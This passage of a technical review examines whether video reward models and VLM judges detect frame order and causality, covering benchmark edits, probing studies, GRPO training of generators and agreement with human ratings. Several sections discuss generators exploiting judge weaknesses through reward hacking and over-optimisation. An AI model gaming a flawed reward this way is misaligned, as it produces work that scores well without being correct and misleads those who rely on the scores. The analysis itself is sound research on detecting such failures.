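VideoReward came first on Temporal Shuffle with 60.8%, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 58.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B with 57.1%. Six of the nine reward models scored no better than chance. Since two general VLMs have the same weakness, training on human preferences can't be its only cause. (GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the study includes no recent frontier model, so a stronger prompted judge might do better.)

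A high average can completely hide a reward model's insensitivity to the order of frames. PickScore has the second-highest average of the nine reward models across all eight edits, 69.7%, even though the order of frames cannot affect its score.

Eight evenly spaced frames include at least one from each of the six segments, so the judge receives frames that are visibly out of order. Missing frames therefore don't explain the failures here, although they did for the cup that slides a fifth of a second early. Giving a judge more frames rarely helps. As the number of frames rose from four, VideoReward improved by 16.9 points to 66.1%, the highest of any judge, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 6.6 and 6.1 points.

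On Frame Hold, the same three judges gained 16 to 25 points from extra frames, and VideoReward reached 82.3%. The difference makes sense because dense sampling of a stuttering clip produces runs of identical frames, which a model can detect by comparing neighbours. Li and colleagues argue that a judge has to relate frames far apart in time to detect a shuffle.

That argument is weakened because a shuffled clip also has up to five joins where the picture jumps. With enough frames, the jumps are also visible between neighbouring frames. People may have scored 100% by noticing them, without working out which event should have come first. Temporal Shuffle therefore shows that most judges miss something obvious, but it doesn't show that people who passed were reasoning about causes.

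Playing a clip backwards avoids the joins. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 212 three-second clips of real events, played in both directions, and excluded cyclic motions that look natural either way. People identified the direction 89.2% of the time, GPT-4.1 60.1% and GPT-5 56.1%. Raising the frame rate from 2 to 30 per second, which gave GPT-4.1 every frame, improved its accuracy only from 57.3% to 60.6%. These models are more than a year old, but the result makes it harder to blame the IsoVRBench failures on an odd choice of edit. Models that fail such tests may still represent the order of events. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can encode this order without its score reflecting it much.

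### Published rankings and the treatment of ties

Developers choosing a judge would probably look at published benchmarks, but these give little guidance about whether a judge can see the order of frames. Li and colleagues compared the nine reward models' ranking on Temporal Shuffle with their rankings on five benchmarks. The rank correlations ran from −0.15 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation would need to be around 0.7 to reach significance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. But the two UnifiedReward models, which lead both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, score close to chance on shuffled clips. VideoReward, the best of the nine on shuffled clips, ranks third and seventh on those benchmarks.

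The other edits show more clearly what the benchmarks measure. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine models in exactly the same order as Weak Gen (5B), which tests whether a judge can tell a strong generator from a weak one. TempCompass is meant to test temporal understanding, but it correlates most strongly (0.80) with Attribute Edit, which is about matching the prompt.

Video question-answering benchmarks have a similar problem. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 32 frames in random order on 51 such benchmarks. The models kept a median of 96% of the accuracy they had with the whole video in order. A model could therefore do very well on most of these benchmarks and still be unable to judge whether a cup moved before or after the hand touched it.

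The IsoVRBench ranking depends on how one counts ties. Some reward models produce so few distinct scores that they often give both clips the same one. LiFT has ten possible scores, assigns one of them to 40% of all clips, and ties on 61% of pairs. The main results count a tie as a wrong answer, on the grounds that people can see the difference. Dropping the tied pairs instead moves VisionReward from seventh to second among the nine reward models and PickScore from second to fifth. LiFT stays last, but its average rises from 19.5% to 50.7%. On Temporal Shuffle, the number of reward models at or below chance falls from six to four.

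*VideoGen-RewardBench* also reports accuracy with and without ties, but its ties are pairs that human annotators could not separate. For a judge used in GRPO, both figures are informative, because a tie in the judge's scores leaves a fault uncorrected, while a wrong ranking reinforces it. LiFT's 11.9% on shuffled clips mostly reflects ties. PickScore almost never ties, so its 45.0% reflects wrong rankings.

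VideoReward ranks first either way. Its 60.8% also depends on how severe the edit is. Eight of the nine reward models scored 7 to 14 points higher on Reduced Steps when the degraded clip had 8 denoising steps instead of 16. Temporal Shuffle, which moves every segment of unusually lively clips, had no such comparison. Swapping two neighbouring segments in an ordinary clip would probably be harder to detect.

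### Training judges on the edits

Because the better clip in each edited pair is already known, the pairs can also serve as training data. Li and colleagues made 20,000 new pairs for each of the eight edits and trained two reward models with the same architecture as VideoReward. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from the same small VLM as VideoReward and uses no human preference data. IsoVRM-VR starts from the trained VideoReward and adds the edited pairs. On prompts not used to train either model, IsoVRM-Q2 picked the original over the shuffled clip 84.9% of the time, and IsoVRM-VR did so 89.5% of the time.

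A two-billion-parameter model can learn to tell shuffled clips from originals. *GT-SVJ* (Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) had already used a similar approach to turn a video generator into a judge, training it to separate real clips from damaged ones, including clips with shuffled frames and swapped time slices. After further training on about 30,000 human annotations, the judge beat VideoReward on two of three preference benchmarks, but those benchmarks can't show whether it had learned about order.

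The new scores are also limited, because IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR were tested on the same eight kinds of edit they were trained on, and only the prompts were new. Both scored at least 99% on six of the eight edits, including Reduced Steps, where people agree with the intended answer only 84% of the time. A judge that gives the intended answer more often than people do on a visible defect presumably detects some trace of the editing process that people don't notice or don't mind. On Temporal Shuffle, that trace may well be the joins.

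The results on backwards clips weakly support this. Matta and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter VLMs on up to 5,000 forward and reversed clips, and the models' accuracy stayed near 50%. Reversing a clip creates no joins for a model to detect. But the two experiments also differ because Matta and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and used far less data. Running IsoVRM-Q2 on reversed clips would be an easy way to learn more.

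*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) proposes a stricter test in which the original and reordered sequences are both plausible but have different correct answers. To pass, a judge would have to check the order of events against the prompt, for instance that the door opens before the dog comes in, because spotting a glitch would not be enough.

Neither kind of reordering tests whether judges can detect the cup that moves too early. That clip has no joins, its frames are in a sensible sequence, and the error lasts a quarter as long as one of the shuffled segments. A direct test would have to shift a single object's motion in time, and none of the eight edits does that.

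Accuracy on human preferences improved less than accuracy on the edits. On a larger set of VBench-2.0 labels than the one in the first table, IsoVRM-Q2 matched human preferences on 60.1% of pairs and VideoReward on 56.3%, but VideoReward was ahead on the other three benchmarks. IsoVRM-VR scored 63.5% on the same labels, and part of that gain may come from the generator shortcut. By its scores, Kling's clips win 81.2% of comparisons and CogVideo's win 9.7%, compared with 64.6% and 28.1% in the human labels. A judge that always favored the generator that usually wins would do well on these labels, so separating the generators more sharply than people do can raise accuracy even if the judge is no more sensitive to time.

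### What the new judges did to a generator

Li and colleagues then used VideoReward, IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR to train three copies of the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B with GRPO, for 300 steps with eight clips per prompt. The reward gave text alignment a weight of 1, and visual quality and motion quality weights of 0.5 each. What a judge has learned from shuffled clips mainly affects the motion score, which has a quarter of the total weight.

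Raters compared the three trained generators in pairs on 80 new prompts, going through the whole set three times. Every row after the first in the table below comes from VBench-2.0, which automatically scores 18 properties of a generator's clips.

| | Before training | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons won | not included | 43.3% | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| Motion order | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
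| Mechanics | 64.4 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Motion rationality | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |
| VBench-2.0 average | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Average without multi-view consistency and diversity | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.9 | 48.5 |

People slightly preferred both new generators to the one trained on VideoReward. The new generators won 56.2% and 57.1% of direct comparisons. Each figure is based on 240 decisions and would be about two standard errors from an even split if those decisions were independent. They aren't, because every prompt counts three times. The raters' three passes agreed with one another on 59.4% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

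VBench-2.0 ranks IsoVRM-VR's generator first and IsoVRM-Q2's second, the reverse of the human ranking. Its average also depends heavily on two properties. Multi-view consistency, which combines how well image points match across frames with how fast the picture moves, rose from 30.7 to about 70 for both new generators. Diversity rose from 47.6 to 81.0 for IsoVRM-VR's generator. Without these two properties, the averages of all four generators, including the untrained one, are within about a point of each other.

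Scores for the three properties closest to causality fell below the untrained generator's under all three reward models. These properties are motion order (whether actions happen in the sequence the prompt gives), mechanics (gravity and similar effects), and motion rationality (whether an action has its proper result, such as food getting smaller after a bite). Training with IsoVRM-VR, the best judge of shuffled clips, produced the lowest score for motion order.

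None of these drops is conclusive on its own. Mechanics and motion rationality are each scored on fewer than 60 clips, so a single clip changes the score by almost two points. All three scores also rely on answers from VLMs, and Zheng and colleagues checked agreement with people only by comparing how often each of four generators won. But the results show no sign that training with a judge trained on shuffled clips helps a generator get events in order. One likely reason is that generators seldom produce anything like a shuffled clip. If none of the eight rollouts for a prompt has that fault, the judge's ability to detect it has no effect on the update.

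The human preference for the new generators may have little to do with time either. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator in these training runs, also made the losing clip in two of the eight edits. IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR had therefore learned to score its typical output below that of a larger model, and training on them could push it towards the larger model's look. When Li and colleagues retrained IsoVRM-Q2 without the generator swaps, it lost only 0.5 to 1.9 points on three preference benchmarks, but they report no matching experiment for the generators. They also left the untrained generator out of the human study, so it is unknown whether people would prefer any of the three new generators to it.

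IsoVRBench shows that most judges leave room for hacking, but a generator would gain from an impossible sequence only if that sequence raised the score in some other way. The imitation training and the penalty for moving away from a reference model both pull the generator towards normal sequences. Finding out whether a generator exploits this weakness requires examining clips it makes after training.

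Li and colleagues report the accuracy of IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR only on edited pairs and existing preference benchmarks, not on clips from the generators trained on their scores. Testing them on those clips would need no new human labels, because raters have already made 720 choices between clips from the three trained generators, and each reward model could score the same clips. If IsoVRM-Q2 agreed with the raters less often on these clips than it agrees with people on ordinary preference pairs, that would be a first sign of over-optimisation, though clips this similar are also harder to rank.

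## Inside the judge: why recognising an order of events does not ensure a correct score

A judge that rates a shuffled clip as highly as the original may have failed to detect the order of events, or may have detected it without using it in the score. The accuracy figures that Li and colleagues reported for shuffled clips can't distinguish between these cases. In November 2026 Choi and colleagues looked for the cause inside VLMs. The models judged written claims about existing videos, not the quality of generated ones, so the findings apply to video rewards only by analogy.

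### One fact, asked three ways

In one of their examples, a cat jumps down from a refrigerator and then walks near a stove. A researcher can ask a VLM which event came first, or show it two claims with opposite orders and ask which is correct. The researcher can also present one claim alone and ask whether it is correct, yes or no. In that last format, the score of claim $c$ about video $v$ is

$$s(v,c) = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}},$$

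where $z$ is a logit, the raw number a model gives a possible next word before converting it to a probability.

Choi and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the same facts about 211 everyday videos in three formats. The model got the order right 64% of the time when asked which event came first and 62% when choosing between two claims. When it scored each claim alone, it gave the true claim a higher score than the reordered one only 52% of the time. Ties count as failures, so random guessing could score slightly below 50%. When the false claim instead described an event from a different video, the model was right more than 90% of the time in every format.

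The drop from 64% to 52% is probably not due to chance. On 54 videos the model answered the question correctly but failed to score the true claim higher, while the opposite happened on only about 29. Still, 64% is a poor result, so the model often could not identify the order in any format.

### Order information inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes between input and answer, without changing the model. It tests whether the model holds information that its answers don't reflect. Choi and colleagues trained one to distinguish true claims about three events from versions with the events reordered.

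The researchers measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher value than a randomly chosen false one, with half credit for ties, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.62, against 0.54 for the model's own scores and 0.50 for a probe trained on scrambled labels. The first probe's accuracy fell substantially when the researchers shuffled or removed the frames, which suggests that it was using the video and not just the wording. The hidden states therefore hold some order information that the scores barely reflect. The researchers don't claim to know why, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

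Order information can also disappear earlier. In a video VLM, an encoder turns frames into numbers, and a projector passes a condensed version to a language model, which answers. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) probed several encoders on Matta and colleagues' forward and reversed clips. Probes of V-JEPA-H, an encoder that models change across frames, reached 88.8% accuracy, about the same as people, and probes of an early version of InternVideo2 reached 81.1%. But the finished VLM from the InternVideo2 family scored 50.0%, even after fine-tuning on the task. When the researchers connected the early InternVideo2 encoder to a language model, accuracy stayed near chance with the usual type of projector but reached 95.1% with one that kept the frames' time dimension intact.

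The encoders of two older Qwen models, which mainly process frames one by one, supported only chance accuracy on order. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the language model seems to build much of the order information itself, with help from positional encoding, the numbers that mark each frame's place in the sequence. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, trained probes on the 4-billion-parameter version to identify a frame's position in the clip. The probes were right 27% of the time at layer 3 and 84% at layer 20, compared with about 10% for guessing. Reversing only the positional numbers cut accuracy at layer 20 to 18%.

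Models differ in how much they rely on those numbers. Rahman reversed the frames but kept the numbers in their original order, then asked the models which way things moved. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer that matched the reversed frames 65% of the time. Molmo2-8B, which has a similar benchmark score, gave the original answer 67% of the time. Ordinary clips don't contain this conflict, but the test shows that two similarly accurate judges can infer order from different inputs.

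### A shared offset and an order gap

For each video, Choi and colleagues split the scores of the true claim, $s^+$, and the reordered claim, $s^-$, into two parts:

$$b = \frac{s^+ + s^-}{2}, \qquad \delta = s^+ - s^-.$$

The offset $b$ is the level the two claims share, and the order gap $\delta$ is how far the judge favours the correct order. Here is an invented example:

| | True claim | Reordered claim | Offset | Order gap |
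|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Video B | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

For both videos, the judge scores the true claim about the order of events above the false one. But the false claim about A scores 3.6 higher than the true claim about B, perhaps because A shows its events more clearly. With a cut-off at zero, the judge accepts both claims about A and rejects both about B. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a true claim with a false one, so the AUC is 0.75. Subtracting each video's offset leaves both true claims at 0.2 and both false claims at −0.2, which raises the AUC to 1.

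In the real data, the offset had a standard deviation of 1.85 logits and the gap had one of 0.91. Scores for true and reordered claims about the same video correlated at 0.89. Subtracting the offsets raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.69.

These figures fit together. If offsets and gaps are independent and roughly normal, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\delta^2/2}}\right),$$

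where $\mu_\delta$ is the average gap, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\delta$ are the two standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. An average gap of 0.32 logits gives 0.55 with the offsets and 0.69 without them. It also implies that the gap favours the wrong order in more than a third of videos, which no correction for offsets can repair. Nor can offsets explain the earlier 52%, because that test compared two claims about the same video. The judge has a weak preference for the right order, and differences between videos then obscure it.

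### Training a judge on reordered claims

Subtracting the offset requires a second claim about the same video, which a judge scoring a single claim doesn't have. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a judge, TemporalJudge, to widen the gap. They built its training data without human labels:

1. They took three segments of a video in chronological order, and the untrained model described each in a short clause.
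2. The model scored every description against every segment. The researchers kept the 60% of examples with the clearest matches, which left 1,933 examples from a pool of 1,493 videos.
3. A template turned the descriptions into a true claim ("First... Then... Finally..."). Swapping two descriptions at a time produced three false ones.
4. The model trained on the loss $\log(1 + e^{2-\delta})$, averaged over the three false claims. A gap of 0.4 costs 1.78 and a gap of 3 costs 0.31. The offset cancels out of $\delta$, so raising every score for a video earns nothing.

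An extra penalty, the content anchor, applies if a claim containing an event from another video scores higher than it did before training. The anchor lowers the average order AUC from 0.84 to 0.79 but raises the content AUC from 0.88 to 0.92.

Training raised the order AUC, averaged over three test sets, from 0.72 to 0.79 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.75 to 0.84 for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 0.51 to 0.67 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Scores before training varied widely by type of video. Untrained Qwen3-VL scored 0.87 on CLEVRER, a set of short simulated collisions, but only 0.57 on the everyday videos of NExT-GQA, where training raised its score to 0.63.

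Most of Qwen3-VL's gain came from comparisons between different videos. When the AUC included only claims about the same video, it rose only from 0.797 to 0.816. The offsets became more spread out during training, but the average gap grew faster. Scoring all six orderings of a claim at test time and subtracting the best competitor's score worked about as well as training. This raised the untrained model's AUC from 0.72 to 0.81 but took six times as many passes. Having the model write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered the AUC to 0.53.

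The training also improved judgements of whether an event fell in the first or second half of a video, but it barely helped with counting collisions. When two actions overlapped, the trained judge still tended to score "before" or "after" above "while" (a same-video AUC of 0.45, up from 0.34). This matters for causality because a hand and the cup it pushes move at the same time.

To check whether the trained judge was using the video's order, the researchers changed the frames but kept the claims and their labels. The table gives the order AUC of the trained Qwen3-VL.

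| Test set | Original frames | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA (everyday videos) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Charades (household actions) | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| CLEVRER (simulated collisions) | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Shuffling the frames brings the judge close to chance, as it should. Under reversal, the claim labelled true is wrong and one of its five reorderings is right. A judge that gave the right claim the top score and scored the others equally would have an AUC of 0.40, so the last column is roughly what we would expect from a judge that follows the frames. On everyday videos, however, the judge had little sensitivity to order even before the frames were shuffled or reversed.

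### Why subtracting a group's average may not help GRPO

In these experiments, the judge compares several claims about one video. In GRPO, it compares several videos made from one prompt, and each video's score may have its own offset. Subtracting the group's mean score removes only the part of the offset that all the videos share. The study trained no generator, so what follows is an inference from its results.

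Suppose a judge scores four rollouts against the claim that a hand touches a cup and then the cup slides. The order gap is 0.4 for each rollout, so a correct one scores 0.2 above its offset and a faulty one scores 0.2 below it.

| Rollout | What happens first | Offset | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup slides | 3.0 | 2.8 | +1.17 |
| 2 | Hand touches | 2.2 | 2.4 | +0.65 |
| 3 | Hand touches | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.39 |
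| 4 | Cup slides | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.43 |

The update most strongly reinforces a rollout with the wrong order and discourages one with the right order. Some of the offset may be deserved if the first clip is better in other ways, but the order of events hardly affects the result.

The real effect could be smaller, because rollouts from one prompt resemble one another more than 211 unrelated videos do, so their offsets probably vary less. Random offsets would mainly slow learning, like other independent judging noise, but GRPO would keep reinforcing an offset tied to something the generator can change, such as close framing.

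Asking the judge to compare two rollouts directly might not solve the problem, because each video still has its own strengths and weaknesses. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested 7-billion-parameter VLMs on sequences of still images, many of them recipe steps. The models gave coherent and shuffled sequences similarly high scores. When they had to choose between two sequences, they were right only about half the time, and they favoured whichever sequence came first by up to 15%. Comparison helped Choi and colleagues' model when both claims concerned one video, but it might not help with two videos. In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues started all eight rollouts for a prompt from the same initial noise, which might keep the rollouts' offsets closer together.

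A more direct remedy would be to score each rollout against both orders, "touches, then slides" and "slides, then touches", and reward the difference. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) describes a similar method for images, which scores one image under two opposing prompts so that biases common to both scores cancel. For video, the difference would still depend on the judge's weak order gap. It would also be near zero for a clip that shows neither event, so the reward would need a separate check that both events happen.

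### Blank, single-frame, shuffled and reversed inputs

Rahman's July 2026 study also shows how much of a VLM's accuracy depends on frame order. The table gives Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on TempCompass, a multiple-choice benchmark of temporal understanding. In the reversed column, the original answer still counts as correct.

| Question type | Blank frames | One frame | Shuffled | Reversed | Normal |
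|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 54% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Speed | 34% | 42% | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Direction | 33% | 35% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| Order of events | 41% | 58% | 50% | 21% | 77% |
| Change in an attribute | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 78% |

A single frame is nearly enough for the model to name an action. Answering questions about speed takes several frames, but the order of the frames hardly matters. Reversing the frames has a large effect only when it changes the right answer. On questions about the order of events, the model does worse with reversed frames than with blank ones, which means it is following the reversed order.

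Expectations about how events normally unfold can override that sequence, though. Rahman also tested seven models on 95 clips that the benchmark plays backwards. For six of the models, 59 to 75% of errors matched the correct answer for the forward clip, compared with about 37% for random errors. When shown a construction time-lapse in reverse, the models answered that the building was going up. A judge with this bias could miss the fault it is meant to detect, an effect that precedes its cause, because it would tend to treat the cause as having come first.

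Training VLMs on questions with checkable answers doesn't reliably make them more sensitive to order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* reports October 2026 experiments that used GRPO to train the VLMs themselves, rewarding correct answers. On 105 questions about simulated collisions, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with frames in order and from 40.0% to 42.9% with frames shuffled. Its largest gain, from 17.1% to 27.6%, came with no frames, so some of what it learned had nothing to do with the video.

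Across all models, training recipes and test sets, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. The intervals were typically about ten points wide, so moderate effects are still possible. One smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did learn to benefit from order, scoring 35.2% with ordered frames and 22.9% with shuffled ones after training. A separate comparison on the 8B model found no clear difference between GRPO and ordinary supervised training in how much they increased this advantage.

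Luo, Prabhu and colleagues reported even smaller effects in *RiskCueBench* (January 2026). They showed VLMs the moments before possible car crashes, arson, violent protests and ship collisions, and asked whether there was a risk. On car crashes, the F1 score, which combines the share of real risks detected with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.67 with normal frames and 0.68 with shuffled or reversed ones. In the other three domains, the score changed by at most 0.02. The researchers concluded that the models lack genuine temporal reasoning.

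Their data don't support a claim that strong. Calling every video risky would give an F1 of 0.67 for car crashes and 0.62 to 0.72 elsewhere, so the models had almost no skill that shuffling could reduce. On average, they also did about as well with only the last frame before the incident as with the whole clip.

All three studies found that a video VLM can keep much of its accuracy without frame order. They differ in whether the task required that order. A person pouring petrol beside a bin is a warning sign in any sequence, so shuffling the frames leaves the right answer unchanged. A shuffled clip may also contain clues to its original order, such as a candle that is shorter in some frames than in others. A small drop in accuracy after shuffling can therefore mean that the model ignores order, that the question doesn't depend on it, or that the model has worked out the original sequence.

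## Comparisons with human ratings of physics and causality

Edited clips and probes test a judge on faults that researchers chose in advance. Developers more often have people rate generated videos and then measure how well the judge's scores match their ratings. Whether a high correlation matters for training depends on which videos the researchers compared.

### Generators, videos and rollouts

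GRPO depends on comparing rollouts for the same prompt. Most published figures for agreement with human ratings come from ranking whole generators or from pooling videos across many prompts and several generators. A judge can do well on both measures and still rank rollouts for the same prompt badly.

Spearman's correlation measures agreement between two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items and no ties, then

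$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation counts pairs instead. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both run from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

Suppose people score three clips from generator A at 6, 5 and 4, and three from generator B at 3, 2 and 1. A judge scores the same clips 4, 5 and 6, then 1, 2 and 3. The judge correctly ranks A above B, and over all six clips $\rho$ is 0.54 and $\tau$ is 0.2. But it ranks each generator's clips in reverse order, so both correlations are −1 within each generator. If B's three clips were rollouts for one prompt, GRPO using this judge's scores as rewards would reinforce the worst clip and discourage the best.

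Neither statistic changes if the judge adds a point to every score. The intraclass correlation does, because it measures whether the scores themselves match. A common version is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between videos, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between the raters' average levels, and $\sigma_e^2$ whatever remains. If people rate five videos from 1 to 5 and the judge rates each a point higher, both rank correlations are 1 but the ICC is 0.83. For GRPO this offset is harmless, since subtracting the group's mean removes it. It matters when a developer keeps every video that scores above a fixed cut-off.

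### A perfect ranking of six generators

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, May 2026) reports that a VLM judge and people ranked six video generators in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1.000. The generators ranged from the small Wan 2.1 1.3B to Veo 3.1 Fast, and each made one clip for each of 50 prompts. Seven annotators made 2,696 choices between pairs of clips. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answered about 157 questions per clip on a five-point scale. A Bradley-Terry model turned each set of results into a ranking.

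The researchers report a p-value of 0.0014, which is the chance of guessing the order of six generators correctly (one in 720). The result therefore rules out a judge that guesses. They interpret it cautiously, as agreement about three tiers of generators.

A judge can rank generators as people do and still be wrong about many single videos, because averaging over prompts hides errors. If people prefer generator A's clip to generator B's on 40 of 50 prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on a random 35% of pairs, it would still put A ahead 88% of the time. With ten times as many prompts, it would almost never fail. A generator ranking can also hide a consistent error, such as a preference for clips with little movement, as long as the error doesn't change which generator wins overall. The annotators agreed with each other on only 66.9% of comparisons.

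For physical mechanics, the judge received every fifth frame of the first 60, which cover about two seconds at 30 frames per second. At that frame rate, the judge's last frame would come just before the cup starts to slide at 2.1 seconds.

### Agreement on single videos

Correlations for individual videos are much lower. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* compares ratings by experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,146 clips of interacting objects, made by using six sampling methods on each of 191 prompts. Both rated every clip from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table gives the Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the two sets of raw scores follow a straight line. The last column converts each correlation $r$ into the chance that Gemini orders two random clips as the experts do, $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, assuming normally distributed scores.

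| Criterion | Correlation with people | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction is present and clear | 0.54 | 68% |
| The interaction causes the object's change | 0.49 | 66% |
| The motion and outcome are physically plausible | 0.37 | 62% |
| The clip flows without cuts or distortions | 0.31 | 60% |

Causality did better than continuity, perhaps because a few frames are often enough to show whether a person's hands folded the paper. A clip in which the interaction never happens would also score badly on clarity and causality. Gemini could not reliably detect sudden scene changes, so the researchers trained a separate detector. The 0.49 is therefore weak evidence that the judge would detect a cup moving a fifth of a second early.

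These correlations pool all 191 prompts, and rollouts for one prompt probably differ less in quality. If their quality varies $k$ times as much as in the whole collection, and the judge's errors stay the same size, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}.$$

With half the variation, the figure for causality falls from 0.49 to 0.27, and the chance of ordering two clips correctly falls from 66% to 59%.

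The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 439 robot videos from four generators and asked ten open-weight VLMs whether each video was physically plausible. On the 320 videos whose prompts matched the starting image, the VLMs' average AUC (the chance that a plausible video scores higher than an implausible one) was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

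The researchers also tried a question that listed specific errors, such as objects that pass through one another, vanish, float or move without contact. The average rose to 0.64. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 0.55 to 0.75 and InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71, while Gemma-3-12B fell from 0.61 to 0.59. Qwen3-VL-32B also improved from 0.645 to 0.720 on VideoPhy-2, a separate set of rated videos. A developer could make this change with very little effort.

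*PhysicsLENS* also measures how much of the agreement comes from recognising the better generators. The prompts for the remaining 119 videos described a property that the starting image didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. On those videos, a predictor that gave each video its generator's average rating reached an AUC of 0.72. The full evaluator, which combined all ten VLMs with measurements of motion, reached 0.71. Among videos from the same generator, the predictor can't do better than chance because it gives them all the same score, whereas the evaluator reached 0.67. That figure is more relevant to training, although it still pools videos from different prompts.

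Measurements can do better than VLMs where the correct answer is known exactly. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a robot's rigid parts can't change length. Its metric KIVA estimates the positions of a robot's joints in each frame, then checks for parts that stretch and for sudden jerks. On 291 human-labelled clips, KIVA detected faulty motion with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for the leading VLMs. A second metric compares several camera views of the same scene. On 300 multi-camera clips, its Spearman correlation with human judgments was 0.749, compared with 0.326 for a VLM.

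Part of KIVA's lead may come from calibration, because the researchers used human labels to set its cut-off for each type of robot. Neither metric checks contact between objects, so a video in which the robot moves perfectly but a cup slides away from its approaching gripper would pass both.

### Time's direction and causality in *YoCausal*

Xie and colleagues tested generators rather than judges, but their results show why a test of time's direction can't replace a test of causality. They used 1,232 real clips from four collections covering everyday events, physics demonstrations, human actions and animals. They added the same noise to each clip and to a reversed copy, at ten levels, and measured how accurately each generator predicted that noise. A larger error means, roughly, that the generator assigns the footage a lower probability.

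Their Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the percentage of clips for which the reversed copy has the larger error, averaged over the four collections. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.0 Pro then sorted the clips by whether they showed one event visibly causing another. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the difference

$$\text{CCI} = \text{RSI}_{\text{causal}} - \text{RSI}_{\text{non-causal}}.$$

A generator that has learned about causes should have a higher RSI on the causal clips, and so a positive CCI. For comparison, people picked out the reversed version of each clip.

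| | RSI, all clips | RSI, causal | RSI, non-causal | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | +8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 56.5% | 54.7% | 59.0% | −4.3 |
| Wan2.2-T2V-A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | +5.5 |
| Wan2.1-T2V-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | +5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | −0.3 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.2% | 38.9% | 44.0% | −5.1 |

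The two LTX models were the most sensitive to the direction of time, but they were no more sensitive to reversals of cause and effect than to other reversals. The two large Wan models showed the opposite pattern. Small differences in CCI mean little, though, because the standard error of each generator's CCI would be nearly three points even if the clips were evenly divided between causal and non-causal.

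On the 500 everyday clips, 11 of the 13 generators scored below 40% on the RSI, and HunyuanVideo scored 25.8%. A generator that cannot tell forward clips from reversed ones should score about 50%, so these generators systematically assigned higher likelihood to the reversed clips. Xie and colleagues suggest that such generators have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time. How the clips were recorded or compressed might also contribute, since HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on the human actions. Subtracting one RSI from another removes such effects only if they are equally strong in causal and non-causal clips.

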